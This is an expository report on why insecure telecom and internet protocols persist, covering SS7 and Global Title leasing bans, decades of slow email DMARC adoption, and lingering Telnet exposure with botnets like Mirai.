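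Ofcom could act because it allocates the numbers from which operators create Global Titles. On 22 April 2025 it banned new Global Title leases immediately and gave existing ones until 22 April 2026. It had proposed nine months but allowed twelve so that legitimate lessees could move to other arrangements. Two uses could continue until 22 October 2026, because moving them required difficult network changes and Ofcom had no evidence of misuse. The rules also ban other businesses from creating Global Titles from numbers that an operator has passed on to them.

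It is unclear whether the owners met the October deadline. Ofcom's web page on the measures, *Consultation* (2024), lists both dates, but Ofcom last updated it in April 2025.

Ofcom's ban on global title leasing requires no new technology and no foreign partner's consent. It affects a small number of operators that earned money from leases, and Ofcom judged that their legitimate tenants had workable alternatives. This is why Ofcom could set a one-year deadline for ending a practice that operators had failed to control themselves. In Commsrisk's *UK Regulator Becomes International Evangelist on Global Title Leasing*, the chair of the GSMA's task force on leasing, writing in a personal capacity, argues that other regulators will find the precedent hard to ignore.

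But the ban removes only one way into the network. It applies to Global Titles made from British numbers, while the SS7 addresses that Citizen Lab lists for the two campaigns came from countries such as Cambodia, Sweden and Rwanda. It also doesn't cover Diameter, which uses a different form of address, so it would not have stopped STA2's Diameter requests, which entered through a machine with an Airtel Jersey name.

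Other attackers do not need to rent access. In November 2026, Enea described a group called SilentAir that hijacked equipment inside mobile networks and intercepted calls and messages, mainly those of people in Taiwan (Kovacs, 2026, *SilentAir Hackers Intercept Calls, SMS From Inside Mobile Networks*). The intercepted texts included login codes (Daws, 2026, *Enea identifies SilentAir spying on Asian mobile operators*). Authentication between operators would not be enough to stop this kind of attack either, because the hijacked equipment belongs to a real operator and can use its credentials.

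### The United States withdraws a broader rule

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to give carriers a general duty instead of banning a particular practice. On 15 January 2025, five days before a change of administration, it ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law required carriers to secure their networks against all unauthorized interception. The FCC said that carriers would probably need basic measures to comply, such as changing default passwords, limiting access by role and requiring more than a password to log in. It also proposed that carriers and many other communications companies write plans for managing security risks.

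In February, three trade associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and the agency, under new leadership, did so on 20 November 2025. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) argues that the 1994 law required carriers to make lawful wiretaps possible in one part of their networks but did not govern how they managed the rest. It also calls the ruling ineffective and favors cooperation, citing carriers' promises to repair known flaws faster, review access controls and share more information about threats.

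Neither the measures in the ruling nor the carriers' promises would authenticate SS7 messages. But the January duty was broad enough that the FCC might later have applied it to calls and texts intercepted through SS7. Its withdrawal removed that possibility and left these rules with no American equivalent of the British ban.

In June 2022, a report commissioned by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American networks and said they could be "readily compromised from anywhere in the world". *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes how CISA kept the report from the public for four years. EPIC, an American privacy organization, requested it in 2024, sued in 2025 and published a redacted version on 19 November 2026. According to EPIC, the report covers flaws in both SS7 and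 Diameter and recommends ways to make the networks more secure.

Senator Ron Wyden, who had pressed for publication, said in a statement quoted by Gallagher that earlier release would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon attacks. In those attacks, suspected Chinese hackers broke into at least nine American telephone and internet companies. The evidence connecting the attacks to SS7 is weak. A former official told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, but this official and another said the hackers did not use it to break in. The FCC attributes the break-ins to publicly known software flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. General security standards might have helped, but replacing SS7 probably would not have kept the hackers out.

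Researchers had demonstrated the SS7 flaw in 2008 and 2014, so secrecy also cannot explain why it persisted. CISA did withhold an official assessment that Congress and the public could have used to pressure carriers.

### When could SS7 end?

SS7 will most likely end when operators close the 2G and 3G networks that need it. They have commercial reasons to do so, as AT&T had for abandoning tones. Traffic on the old networks is falling, maintenance is expensive, and operators want to reuse the radio frequencies for 4G and 5G. GSMA's *Technology upgrades and legacy network sunsets on the rise* counted 131 networks due to close by 2030, 61 of them in 2025.

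British operators have told the government that they will not offer 2G or 3G after 2033. By April 2025, Vodafone and EE had closed their 3G networks and Three had closed most of its network, but no operator had announced a date for closing 2G. Some regulators have moved faster. Kuwait and Qatar ordered operators to close 3G during 2025, and Qatar also banned imports of phones that work only on 2G and 3G.

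Old devices slow these closures. The GSMA mentions utility meters, elevators and emergency-call systems that still depend on 2G or 3G, as well as the price of newer phones. An elevator can outlast several generations of phone, and its owner gains little from replacing a connection that works. The GSMA also expects 3G to make up 55 percent of the closures by 2030, and an operator that closes 3G but keeps 2G still needs SS7.

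An operator that has closed its own 2G and 3G networks must still keep SS7 for customers who travel. Ofcom says that British operators will need SS7 access and Global Titles after 2033 for roaming in countries where 2G or 3G remains. The GSMA expects closures of 2G or 3G networks by 2030 in 62 percent of European countries and 34 percent of those in Asia Pacific. These countries may still have other 2G or 3G networks in service, so the figures overstate how close the two regions are to no longer needing SS7.

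Any end date for SS7 is therefore a guess, but these schedules set some limits. SS7 will almost certainly still connect some operators in 2035, only two years after the last British closures, and more likely than not in 2040, 32 years after Engel's demonstration and 60 after the first specification. Large operators could shorten SS7's remaining life by refusing its messages from abroad once few of their customers needed 2G or 3G there. They would still have to enforce authentication on Diameter, or attackers could keep locating phones after SS7 is gone.

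## Why did email sender authentication take decades?

For thirty years after 1982, owners of email domains (the part of an address after the @ sign) had no widely used way to ask other mail servers to refuse messages that forged their domain in the sender address readers see. DMARC made this possible in 2012, but in 2026 most domains still do not ask for it. Getting the necessary cooperation was harder than finding the technique. Domain owners had to publish records, receiving servers had to check them, and owners who chose a strict policy risked losing genuine mail. Adoption sped up when the US government, and later Google, Yahoo and Microsoft, required DMARC, though many senders did only the minimum.

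### What the 1982 protocol accepts

*Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Postel, 1982) defined SMTP, which mail servers still use in later versions. The sending computer gives a MAIL command naming the sender, then a RCPT command naming the recipient, and then the message itself. No step requires the receiving server to check the sender's address. The message has its own From line, which mail programs display. This address can differ from the one in the MAIL command, as a letterhead can differ from the return address on the envelope, and a forger can put any address in either place.

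SMTP also let servers relay mail between computers that had no direct connection to each other. Spammers used open relays, which are servers that relay mail for anyone, to hide where their mail came from and to make somebody else's server deliver it. In February 1999 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, recommended that every mail server be able to refuse unauthorized relaying. This did not stop forgery, because a forger can connect directly to the recipient's server and give a false sender address.

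### How a forged invoice passes SPF and DKIM but fails DMARC

Suppose a forger wants a pharmacy to pay a false invoice that appears to come from its drug wholesaler. The forger rents a server, registers a domain, and writes a message with the wholesaler's address in the From line. The pharmacy's mail server can apply three checks, which CISA's *BOD 18-01* explains to US agencies.

The first check is SPF (Sender Policy Framework). The wholesaler uses the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names, to publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The pharmacy's server takes the domain from the MAIL command, looks up that domain's list, and checks whether the connecting server is on it. The forger's message would fail this check if it gave the wholesaler's domain, but it gives the newly registered domain, whose list includes the rented server. The message passes, and the pharmacist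 still sees the wholesaler's address.

With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sender's server signs each message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature using a public key published in the DNS. A valid signature shows that the domain named in it signed the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts. The forger cannot sign for the wholesaler but can sign for the new domain or leave the signature out. SPF and DKIM also lack a widely used way for the wholesaler to tell receiving servers what to do with mail that fails the checks.

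DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) connects these checks to the address that the pharmacist sees. At least one of them must pass for the domain in the From line, or by default for a related domain, such as a subdomain of it. This match is called alignment. The invoice passes SPF and DKIM, but only for the forger's domain, so it fails DMARC. The pharmacy's server then looks up the policy that the wholesaler has published:

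- "reject" asks it to refuse the message;
- "quarantine" asks it to put the message in the junk folder;
- "none" gives no guidance.

Under "none", the pharmacy's server handles the invoice as if the wholesaler had no policy, and may well deliver it. The wholesaler can still receive reports about mail sent in its name. These can reveal an outside company that the wholesaler may have forgotten sends its newsletters or bills, and whose mail "reject" would also block. CISA regards "none" as a temporary setting that makes sense only with reports. But in August 2026, Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* found that 20.7 percent of domains with a DMARC record gave no address for receiving the regular summary reports.

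### From a patent dispute to a standard

| Milestone | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw publicly known | August 1982 | The published protocol lets senders state their own address |
| Replacement available | January 2012 | Fifteen organizations announce DMARC |
| Replacement used by the majority | Not reached | About 37 percent of the most popular web domains have an enforcing policy ("quarantine" or "reject") |
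| Old form refused by default | Only in part, from 2022 | Gmail requires some form of authentication; large providers later add rules for bulk senders |
| Last known use | Still in service in 2026 | Forgers can still use the names of unprotected domains |

The starting date is debatable. Any engineer could see the weakness in the 1982 protocol, but it may not have worried anyone while the network was small. Counting from 2004, when the IETF tried to fix it, gives a lifetime of 22 years so far instead of 44.

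In 2004 an IETF working group called MARID tried to agree on a DNS record listing a domain's authorized mail servers. Its schedule was tight, with a draft standard due in August, and the IETF closed the group on 22 September. Hardie (2004), in *IETF MARID Working Group to Close*, blamed fundamental disagreements about what the record should contain and how servers should check it. Data from existing deployments had not shown that any approach was clearly better.

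Patents made agreement harder. Microsoft's Sender ID, a leading proposal, checked an address taken from the message headers, whereas SPF checked the one in the MAIL command. Sandbo (2004), in *Updated Microsoft's Statement about IPR*, disclosed patent applications in several countries that would probably cover any implementation combining two of the Sender ID specifications. Earlier that month, Apache Software Foundation's *Apache projects unable to deploy Sender ID* (2004) had rejected Microsoft's license terms on behalf of two projects, the spam filter SpamAssassin and a mail server. According to *IETF Shutters E-Mail Working Group*, AOL, once the biggest supporter of Sender ID after Microsoft, also withdrew and continued its work on SPF.

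Hardie proposed that the rival groups publish their designs as experiments and gather experience. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of SPF, dates SPF's first specification to 2006. The first DKIM standard followed in 2007. The dispute may have delayed sender authentication by a couple of years, but 22 years had passed before MARID tried to agree on a standard, and adoption was still slow after SPF and DKIM had specifications.

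Fifteen organizations announced DMARC on 30 January 2012. A year later, DMARC covered about two billion mailboxes on the receiving side, but only 450 sending domains had published policies. The IETF issued the specification in 2015 as RFC 7489, with Informational status, so it was not an official standard. The current version dates from 20 May 2026. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) describes three documents on the IETF's Standards Track, RFC 9989 for the protocol and RFCs 9990 and 9991 for its reports. PowerDMARC's *DMARC RFC 9989, 9990, and 9991 Replace RFC 7489* lists them as Proposed Standards and notes that the protocol keeps its version number.

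The DMARC revision changes only details, such as removing a setting that applied a policy to only a percentage of failing messages and adding one for nonexistent subdomains, which a forger might invent. DMARC took 14 years to move from announcement to the Standards Track. The delay probably mattered little to senders, since Google and the US government had both already required DMARC.

### Why early adopters gained little

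A wholesaler's DMARC record protects only the customers whose mail servers check it, and a server that checks DMARC can stop forged mail only when the impersonated domain has published a policy. AT&T had the same problem with its telephone exchanges, but it could decide what to do at both ends of a trunk line.

*Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) tested whether 35 email services authenticated the senders of incoming mail. The researchers sent each service messages that forged a domain they owned, and recorded whether it looked up the domain's SPF, DKIM and DMARC records. Sixteen services checked all three, fifteen checked SPF or DKIM but not the DMARC policy, and four checked nothing. A "reject" policy would therefore have had no effect at 19 of the 35 services, six years after DMARC was announced. Because the services differed in size, those 19 did not necessarily hold more than half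 of all mailboxes.

Mail servers could not refuse all unauthenticated mail without rejecting many honest senders who had not yet set up authentication. Domain owners who didn't set it up therefore lost little, and forgers could send mail under any of their domains.

Adoption could also do harm because genuine mail sometimes fails the checks, as *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) explains. If someone's old university address forwards mail to a current one, the university's server makes the final delivery. The original sender's SPF list does not include that server, so SPF fails. The DKIM signature survives if the university does not change the message. A mailing list usually changes the subject line, footer or another part of the message, which breaks the signature. The list may put its own domain in the MAIL command so that SPF passes, but this domain does not match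 the author's address in the From line. DMARC then fails even though the message is genuine. The study found that these failures made administrators less eager to deploy DKIM and DMARC.

Enforcing sender authentication could disrupt legitimate email, as happened in April 2014 when Yahoo changed its domain's policy to "reject" to stop forgeries of its users' addresses. When a Yahoo user wrote to a mailing list, other providers that honored the policy refused the list's copies. Some list software then suspended the subscribers whose providers had refused the messages, including people who had never used Yahoo. Many lists later worked around the problem by replacing the author's address with their own. The change protected Yahoo, but much of the disruption fell on list operators and users of other services.

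ARC, a technical remedy from 2019 that has only experimental status, lets forwarding servers pass on the results of earlier checks. Google took a simpler approach in its bulk-sender rules, and its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* exempts forwarded mail and mailing lists from the alignment requirement.

### What the US directive achieved in a year

On 16 October 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security issued BOD 18-01, an order to federal civilian agencies. It gave them 90 days to publish SPF and DMARC records, with a DMARC policy of at least "none", and one year to set the policy to "reject" for all the domains they had registered and all hosts that sent mail. Agencies had to report their progress every 30 days. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) reports that the department tracked the compliance of 99 agencies.

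Three security companies measured adoption around the deadline, each using a different list of domains. Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* gives Agari's figures, in which the share of domains with a DMARC record rose from about 18 percent to 85 percent, and the share with a "reject" policy rose from under 10 percent to 74 percent of 1,144 domains. Proofpoint's *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline* found that the share with a record rose from 20 to 74 percent, and that 60.5 percent of 1,311 domains were fully compliant. Valimail's *Half of Federal Agencies on Track with DHS Email Requirement* (2018) counted 655 compliant domains out of 1,315, or 50 percent, a week before the deadline. At the start, 4 percent had a "reject" policy.

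Counts of how many agencies met the deadline differ, but all show rapid change. The half-life of federal domains without "reject" was less than seven months by Agari's figures and about 13 months by Valimail's. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that DMARC adoption passed 91 percent within 18 months and eventually 99 percent.

Many of the conversions were easy. SecurityWeek reported Agari's finding that two-thirds of the federal domains with a "reject" policy were not set up to send email. Their owners could have all mail from those domains rejected without first tracking down legitimate senders. Protecting these domains was still worthwhile, because a forger can use the name of an idle government domain. MeriTalk later reported another Valimail count, in which 79 percent of federal agencies had DMARC records and 93 percent of those enforced them, compared with about 30 percent enforcement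 in the private sector.

### What Google, Yahoo and Microsoft achieved

Google could push senders to authenticate their mail by refusing to deliver it otherwise, though it could not order them to. In 2022 it began to require either SPF or DKIM on all mail to Gmail addresses. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, reported that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75 percent. Kumaran also announced stricter rules from February 2024 for bulk senders, who send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Bulk senders need both SPF and DKIM, a DMARC record and an aligned From address. Yahoo introduced similar rules.

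By October 2024, Google had counted 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users and 265 billion fewer such messages sent that year, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Fifty percent more bulk senders followed Google's recommended security practices. Yahoo reported a 70 percent increase in the use of authentication, according to Validity's *Yahoo's Take on Key Email Developments in 2024*.

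If the 65 percent reduction started from the level that the 2022 rule had produced, unauthenticated mail reaching Gmail users fell by about 91 percent in total. If that 65 percent reduction amounted to the 265 billion messages, more than 140 billion still arrived. Google's figures also combine two causes of the decline, senders starting to authenticate and Gmail rejecting mail from those who do not.

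The effect on domains was smaller, and it was mostly adoption without enforcement. Red Sift's *2.3 million organizations embrace DMARC compliance* counted 2.32 million new adopters of DMARC between February and December 2024, more than twice the pace of the year before. They made up about 3 percent of the 72.85 million domains that Red Sift tracked. The share of DMARC domains with an enforcing policy fell from 18 percent to less than 14 percent in the year to September 2024, according to Dark Reading. That share could fall even if existing users kept their policies, because Google accepts the non-enforcing policy "none", and most new adopters chose it or stayed with it for fear of blocking their own mail.

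The Certified Senders Alliance's *Learnings and Exciting News on Sender Requirements* describes the acceptance of "none" as a grace period and predicts stricter rules. So far, Google has instead enforced the existing rules more strictly. In November 2025 it began rejecting more non-compliant mail, temporarily or permanently, but it still accepted "none".

On 5 May 2025, Microsoft began applying its rules to domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com accounts. Its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* requires SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and describes a first stage in which failing mail goes to the junk folder. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*, Microsoft then decided to reject such mail, partly because senders and recipients might not understand why a message was in the junk folder. Valimail (2026) found that the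 share of domains with an enforcing policy rose from 35 to 42 percent during 2025, but the effect of Microsoft's rules is hard to isolate because Gmail was already enforcing similar rules and became stricter later that year.

At that pace, the half-life of domains without an enforcing policy would be about six years, compared with roughly seven to 13 months for federal domains without "reject" under BOD 18-01. The populations differ, and one year is a short basis for a projection. Still, the gap is what one would expect, because the directive required "reject" while the email providers required only a record that need not enforce anything. When Google required that mail actually be authenticated, senders complied quickly.

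The providers' rules also burden small senders. *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that small and independent senders face significant and often opaque barriers to getting their mail delivered, and the Certified Senders Alliance notes that small businesses often lack the expertise to set up authentication.

### How many domains are protected in 2026?

The answer depends heavily on which domains are counted. Chenard's colleagues at Palisade, an email authentication company, examined the most popular web domains. DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) covers a much longer list of websites. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) covers organizations in a single industry.

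| Source | Date | Domains or organizations counted | With a DMARC record | With an enforcing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chenard | 14 August 2026 | 99,300 of the top 100,000 web domains | 58.1% | 37% |
| DMARCguard | 27 February 2026 | 5,499,028 domains on the Tranco list of popular sites | Not compared | About 30% |
| *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* | March 2026 | 129 organizations | 71% | 40% |

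Chenard reports that 64.0 percent of the domains with a record enforce it, which is 37 percent of all the domains in the study. The DMARCguard figure rests on the assumption that the 69.6 percent of domains DMARCguard classes as vulnerable are those without an enforcing policy. Valimail's 2026 figures are higher, at 78 percent of domains with a record and 42 percent enforcing it. In all four sets of figures, most domains lack an enforcing policy.

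These figures count domains, so a large bank counts as much as an abandoned shop. Because a few large senders produce much of the world's email, the protected share of messages is probably higher than the protected share of domains. The unprotected domains still matter, because a forger can forge mail from any of them.

A large email provider can supply the tools, but the domain owner still has to find every legitimate sender and then change the DMARC policy. Among domains whose incoming mail appeared to go through Microsoft 365, Chenard found that 89.4 percent had DMARC records, but only 68.3 percent of the domains with records enforced them.

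### What authentication does not stop

Even if the wholesaler publishes "reject" and every mail server honors it, the forger can register a lookalike domain, with one letter changed or the word "billing" added, and set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for it. The false invoice then passes every check because it comes from the domain in its From line. The forger can also put the wholesaler's name next to an unrelated address, since many mail programs show the name more prominently. A third option is to break into the wholesaler's real mailbox and send the invoice from there.

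An SPF record is poor evidence that a site is honest. *PhiShark2026* (2026) found SPF records in 28.4 percent of 18,089 scans of phishing sites, compared with 50.7 percent for harmless sites. These figures do not measure how many phishing emails pass SPF, because the domain that hosts a phishing site may not be the one that sent the email.

Small Wars Journal's *A Maginot Line in Cyberspace*, an early critique of BOD 18-01, argued that DMARC did not solve phishing and that adversaries routinely got around it. *Agentic AI* reports that the best-resourced attackers adapted by moving from bulk spam to targeted phishing and business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. DMARCguard cites FBI figures that put losses from business email compromise at $2.77 billion in 2024, across 21,442 complaints. DMARC could have stopped only the cases in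 which the criminal forged the exact domain of the impersonated organization.

Kumaran, who manages Gmail's security, told Lemos that it would be good if all attacks were authenticated, because filters work better when a message's origin is known. Gmail users reported 35 percent fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. But Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, attributes the drop to several new security features, including a language model trained to recognize spam, so how much authentication contributed is unknown.

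## Why can Telnet still be reached on the internet?

Hundreds of thousands of machines still accept Telnet connections from the open internet, three decades after SSH offered a safer way to do the same job. Insecure patterns can persist even when replacing them needs no coordination. The administrator of a Telnet server can switch to SSH without waiting for anybody else, whereas a mobile operator cannot drop SS7 alone. Professional administrators largely did abandon Telnet quickly, but manufacturers kept building it into routers, cameras and other equipment that often has no administrator, or has software that nobody can update.

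| Milestone | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw publicly known | By 1993 | Engineers add optional authentication to Telnet |
| Replacement available | 1995 | Tatu Ylönen develops SSH |
| Replacement used by the majority | By 2016 | Internet scans find SSH much more often than Telnet |
| Old form refused by default | Only in part, from 2026 | A large manufacturer begins blocking insecure protocols on new installations |
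| Last known use | Still in service in 2026 | Scans find several hundred thousand Telnet servers |

The flaw may have been obvious long before 1993. The security company Rapid7 traces Telnet to a September 1969 specification, and the original versions had no encryption.

### How Telnet and SSH send a password

Suppose a technician in one city needs to change a setting on a router in another. The technician's Telnet program connects to port 23 on the router. The port number identifies which of the router's programs the connection is for. The technician then enters a user name and password, and the Telnet program sends everything typed as plain text. Anyone who controls a machine along the route can copy the password and log in later, or alter the commands on their way to the router.

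Telnet's designers wanted people to use a distant computer as if it were in the same room, and they left the login to that computer's operating system. *SoK* (Fiebig, Lichtblau and colleagues, 2016) explains that protocols of that period assumed everyone on the network was cooperating. Engineers gave Telnet optional authentication in 1993 and proposed a way to encrypt it in 2000, but by then SSH was available.

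Ylönen designed SSH as a secure alternative to Telnet and similar tools, according to *Terrapin Attack* (2023), a study of its cryptography. With SSH, the technician's login goes as follows:

1. The technician's program and the router agree on a secret key, and the router proves its identity.
2. Both sides begin encrypting everything they send.
3. The technician sends a password, or proves possession of a private key.
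4. The router accepts commands over the encrypted connection.

A machine along the route now sees only scrambled data.

To replace Telnet with SSH, an administrator installs SSH alongside it, checks that SSH works and turns Telnet off. The people who log in are usually colleagues, so no outside company has to agree to the switch. Softpedia's *SSH adoption is gaining ground over Telnet* reports that Rapid7 found much more SSH than Telnet in 2016 and concluded that system administrators clearly preferred SSH.

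Fiebig and colleagues write that Telnet use should have fallen almost to zero after 1995. Instead, Telnet again became the default way to access home routers, storage systems and other connected devices. Manufacturers often started with ready-made firmware, the software built into a device, which already included a simple Telnet server. People were therefore installing new devices with Telnet while administrators were removing old servers.

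### What the scans count

Scanners count Telnet servers by trying to open a connection to port 23 at every internet address. The quickest method counts every address that replies. *National Exposure Index* (Rudis, Beardsley et al., 2017) used this method for Rapid7's early figures.

Counting every reply to a scan as a Telnet server overstates the number of real servers. *LZR* (Izhikevich, Teixeira and Durumeric, 2023) followed up on replies across several ports and found that 28 percent of the services that first replied did not allow any exchange of data. Many of the replies came from firewalls, which can answer for machines that run nothing on that port. A more careful scanner waits for the greeting that a Telnet server sends, such as a request for a login name.

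Shadowserver, a nonprofit security organization, records this greeting in the *Accessible Telnet Report* it sends to network owners. TechRadar's *Experts flag around 800,000 Telnet servers exposed to remote attacks* (2026) gives the report's worldwide total. In the same month, TXOne Networks, an industrial security company, searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

| Date | Count | Method |
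|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 14.8 million | Rudis and colleagues: addresses that reply on port 23 |
| 2016 | 10.6 million | Fiebig and colleagues: devices with an open Telnet port, from Shodan |
| 2017 | 9,995,851 | Rudis and colleagues: addresses that reply on port 23 |
| 2020 | 2,829,555 | Rapid7: systems found in its Telnet scan, of which it could classify 13.7 percent |
| January 2026 | About 800,000 | Shadowserver: addresses with a Telnet fingerprint on port 23 |
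| 25 January 2026 | 214,000 | TXOne Networks: hosts on any port that Shodan identifies as Telnet |

The counts are not strictly comparable. Two counts from 2016 differ by four million, and of two from January 2026, one is almost four times the other. Some of the apparent fall between 2017 and 2020 may come from better identification of real servers. Rapid7 used the same method in 2016 and 2017, and its count fell by about a third. It also reports a fall of 13 percent from 2019 to 2020.

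Scans of port 23 also miss Telnet servers on other ports. In a sample of 0.1 percent of internet addresses, Izhikevich and colleagues found only 5.5 percent of Telnet services on port 23. The 2,606 hosts they found there suggest about 2.6 million worldwide, close to Rapid7's count for 2020. That count was therefore probably about right for port 23.

### How long would Telnet take to disappear?

From 2020 to January 2026, the count fell from 2,829,555 to about 800,000. That is 1.8 halvings in a little under six years, so the half-life was a little over three years. At the same rate, reaching 10,000 would take another 6.3 halvings, or about 20 years, until about 2046.

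However, much of the decline may have come from one company. Rapid7 attributes 1,320,360 of the systems exposed in 2020 to Telecom Argentina, which leaves 1,509,195 for the rest of the world. Telecom Argentina could have nearly halved the global count by blocking port 23 or changing the settings on its equipment.

Something like this seems to have happened. TechRadar gives Shadowserver's January 2026 figure for all of South America as 170,000, and CPO Magazine puts Brazil alone at 119,000, which leaves about 51,000 for Argentina and the other countries. Excluding Telecom Argentina, exposure took almost six years to halve. If that rate continued, the count would not reach 10,000 until the 2060s.

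But Rapid7's figure for Telecom Argentina is doubtful, because the 50 providers in Rapid7's list add up to about 3.18 million systems, more than the worldwide total it reports. Rapid7 also ranks China ahead of Argentina, which is hard to reconcile with the list. In the sample by Izhikevich and colleagues, one of Telecom Argentina's networks had the largest share of Telnet hosts on port 23, but that was only 8.7 percent. The provider has other networks, and its exposure may have grown before Rapid7's scan, but its share may still have been well below half.

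A half-life of three to six years is therefore easier to defend than a single figure. Even this range assumes a constant rate of decline, which is rare in installed bases.

### Who still runs Telnet?

Many of the devices exposing Telnet that Rapid7 could identify in 2020 were professional network equipment, including 278,472 from Cisco, 108,065 from Huawei, 73,511 from MikroTik and 70,821 from HP. Rapid7 concluded that most of the exposed Telnet services at internet providers ran on the providers' own core routers and switches, not on customers' equipment. It also cited estimates that 14 percent of the Cisco devices and 11 percent of the Huawei devices accepted default passwords.

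These companies employ people who know how to use SSH, so lack of expertise is a poor explanation for why Telnet can still be reached. But professional equipment may be overrepresented in the sample, since Rapid7 could not identify the maker of most systems and a cheap camera may return less identifying information than a Cisco router.

Evidence from Japan points to consumer and office devices. *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Oct-Dec 2025)* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency response team, JPCERT/CC, examined the Japanese machines that were sending traffic to port 23 on other machines. On some days, about 80 percent appeared to be video recorders, such as those used with security cameras. Malware had probably infected many of them and was using them to look for more victims. This shows that such equipment remains online and poorly secured, although it doesn't prove that the recorders themselves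 ran Telnet.

Some owners know about the problem and still keep Telnet because their equipment cannot run a current version of SSH. Obenour (2026) describes their choices in *Telnetd Vulnerability Report*, a discussion on a security mailing list. SSH's developers drop old encryption methods as these become unsafe, and a device whose software cannot be updated may support only the old ones. Its owner can keep an outdated SSH program, find software made for old equipment, or use a protocol that never changes, such as Telnet. Telnet has no encryption that could become obsolete, so a new computer can still connect to a very old device.

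Obenour considers specialized software the safest of these choices but also the most difficult. Even SSH would not protect a device if an attacker could exploit a flaw in its basic networking software. Obenour therefore recommends placing a computer that does receive updates in front of the device and physically securing the connection between them. Health-ISAC's *Active Exploitations of an 11-Year-Old Critical Telnetd Vulnerability* (2026) similarly advises healthcare providers to move equipment they cannot patch to a separate part of the network, where Telnet remains in use but an internet scan can't find it.

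### What did Mirai change?

Insecure Telnet devices had already made large attacks possible before 2016. Fiebig and colleagues report that the Carna botnet, a group of hijacked machines controlled by one operator, used about 1.2 million of them in 2012. The Mirai botnet made the danger much more visible in late 2016, when its operators used hijacked devices to overwhelm well-known websites with traffic.

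According to Merit Network, an American research network, a device infected with Mirai searched the internet for Telnet servers on ports 23 and 2323. When it found one, it tried factory-set user names and passwords, such as "admin" for both. If a pair worked, the botnet installed its malware, and that device could then join attacks. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) measured a peak of 600,000 infections, mostly in embedded devices such as cameras and routers.

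Mirai logged in with factory passwords and did not need to intercept them, so it would have worked just as well if the devices had used SSH, which is encrypted, instead of Telnet. Besides replacing Telnet, manufacturers had to give each device its own password or disable remote access. Fiebig and colleagues recommended a unique password for every device and a physical switch for Telnet that is off by default.

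Rudis and colleagues say the fall from 14.8 million to just under 10 million by 2017 was almost certainly due to internet providers blocking port 23 in response to Mirai and botnets knocking devices offline. They do not estimate how much each contributed. An owner may never have noticed that a camera was attacking websites, but the provider had to carry the traffic and could block port 23 for many customers at once, without asking them to change a setting.

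Later measurements support the idea that provider filtering matters. In *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) scanned 15 blocks of addresses in India, China and the United States that another team had studied in 2021. The blocks use IPv6, the newer internet address system. By 2025, the number of routers and similar devices found had risen from 52.7 million to 244.9 million, but the number with exposed Telnet had fallen from 180,000 to 2,500. Exposure of the seven other services they compared also fell, so individual owners are unlikely to be responsible. Xie and colleagues suggest that many providers tightened their filters as their networks grew.

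The fall is too steep to use as a half-life for Telnet in general, partly because the 2025 scan covered only part of each block. Filtering also leaves the Telnet server running, so a camera behind a filter may still accept Telnet connections from an infected laptop in the same house. The camera can also become visible again if the provider removes the filter.

IPv6 may also expose devices that older scans could not see. Under IPv4, the devices in most homes share one public address, and the router usually prevents outsiders from connecting to them directly. IPv6 can give each device its own public address. *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?* (2025) reports replies from millions of devices inside home networks over IPv6 and warns that botnets could now reach them. Xie and colleagues found 345,800 routers and similar devices with Telnet exposed over IPv6 across 73 countries and regions, about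 71 percent of them in Latin America and the Caribbean.

It is harder to establish how much hardware retirement contributed, because none of the scans distinguishes a discarded router from one behind a new filter. Retirement must explain part of the decline, since a device that cannot run SSH stops using Telnet only when its owner disables or discards it. Filtering better explains sudden falls across a whole network, because owners replace equipment gradually.

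Mirai did not end the practice of leaving Telnet reachable. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* reports that Mirai's method still works largely unchanged on home routers, video recorders and cameras, nearly ten years after its code was published. *Analyzing Unsolicited Internet Traffic* (2026) also found both of Mirai's Telnet ports among the five most targeted high-risk ports. Attackers evidently still find enough Telnet servers to make searching worthwhile.

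### The dispute over January 2026

On 20 January 2026, security researchers published details of CVE-2026-24061, a flaw in the Telnet server from GNU Inetutils, a free collection of network tools. The server passes the user name supplied by the caller to the operating system's login program. If an attacker supplies "-f root" instead of a name, the login program treats it as an instruction to skip the password check and gives the attacker full control. SQL injection also works by supplying data that a program treats as a command.

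The flaw had been in the software since May 2015. Censys' *January 27 Advisory* (2026) says it went unnoticed for about 11 years, and that attackers began trying to exploit it within hours of the flaw being published. The software's developers fixed this implementation bug with a patch, but a patched server still sends passwords as readable text.

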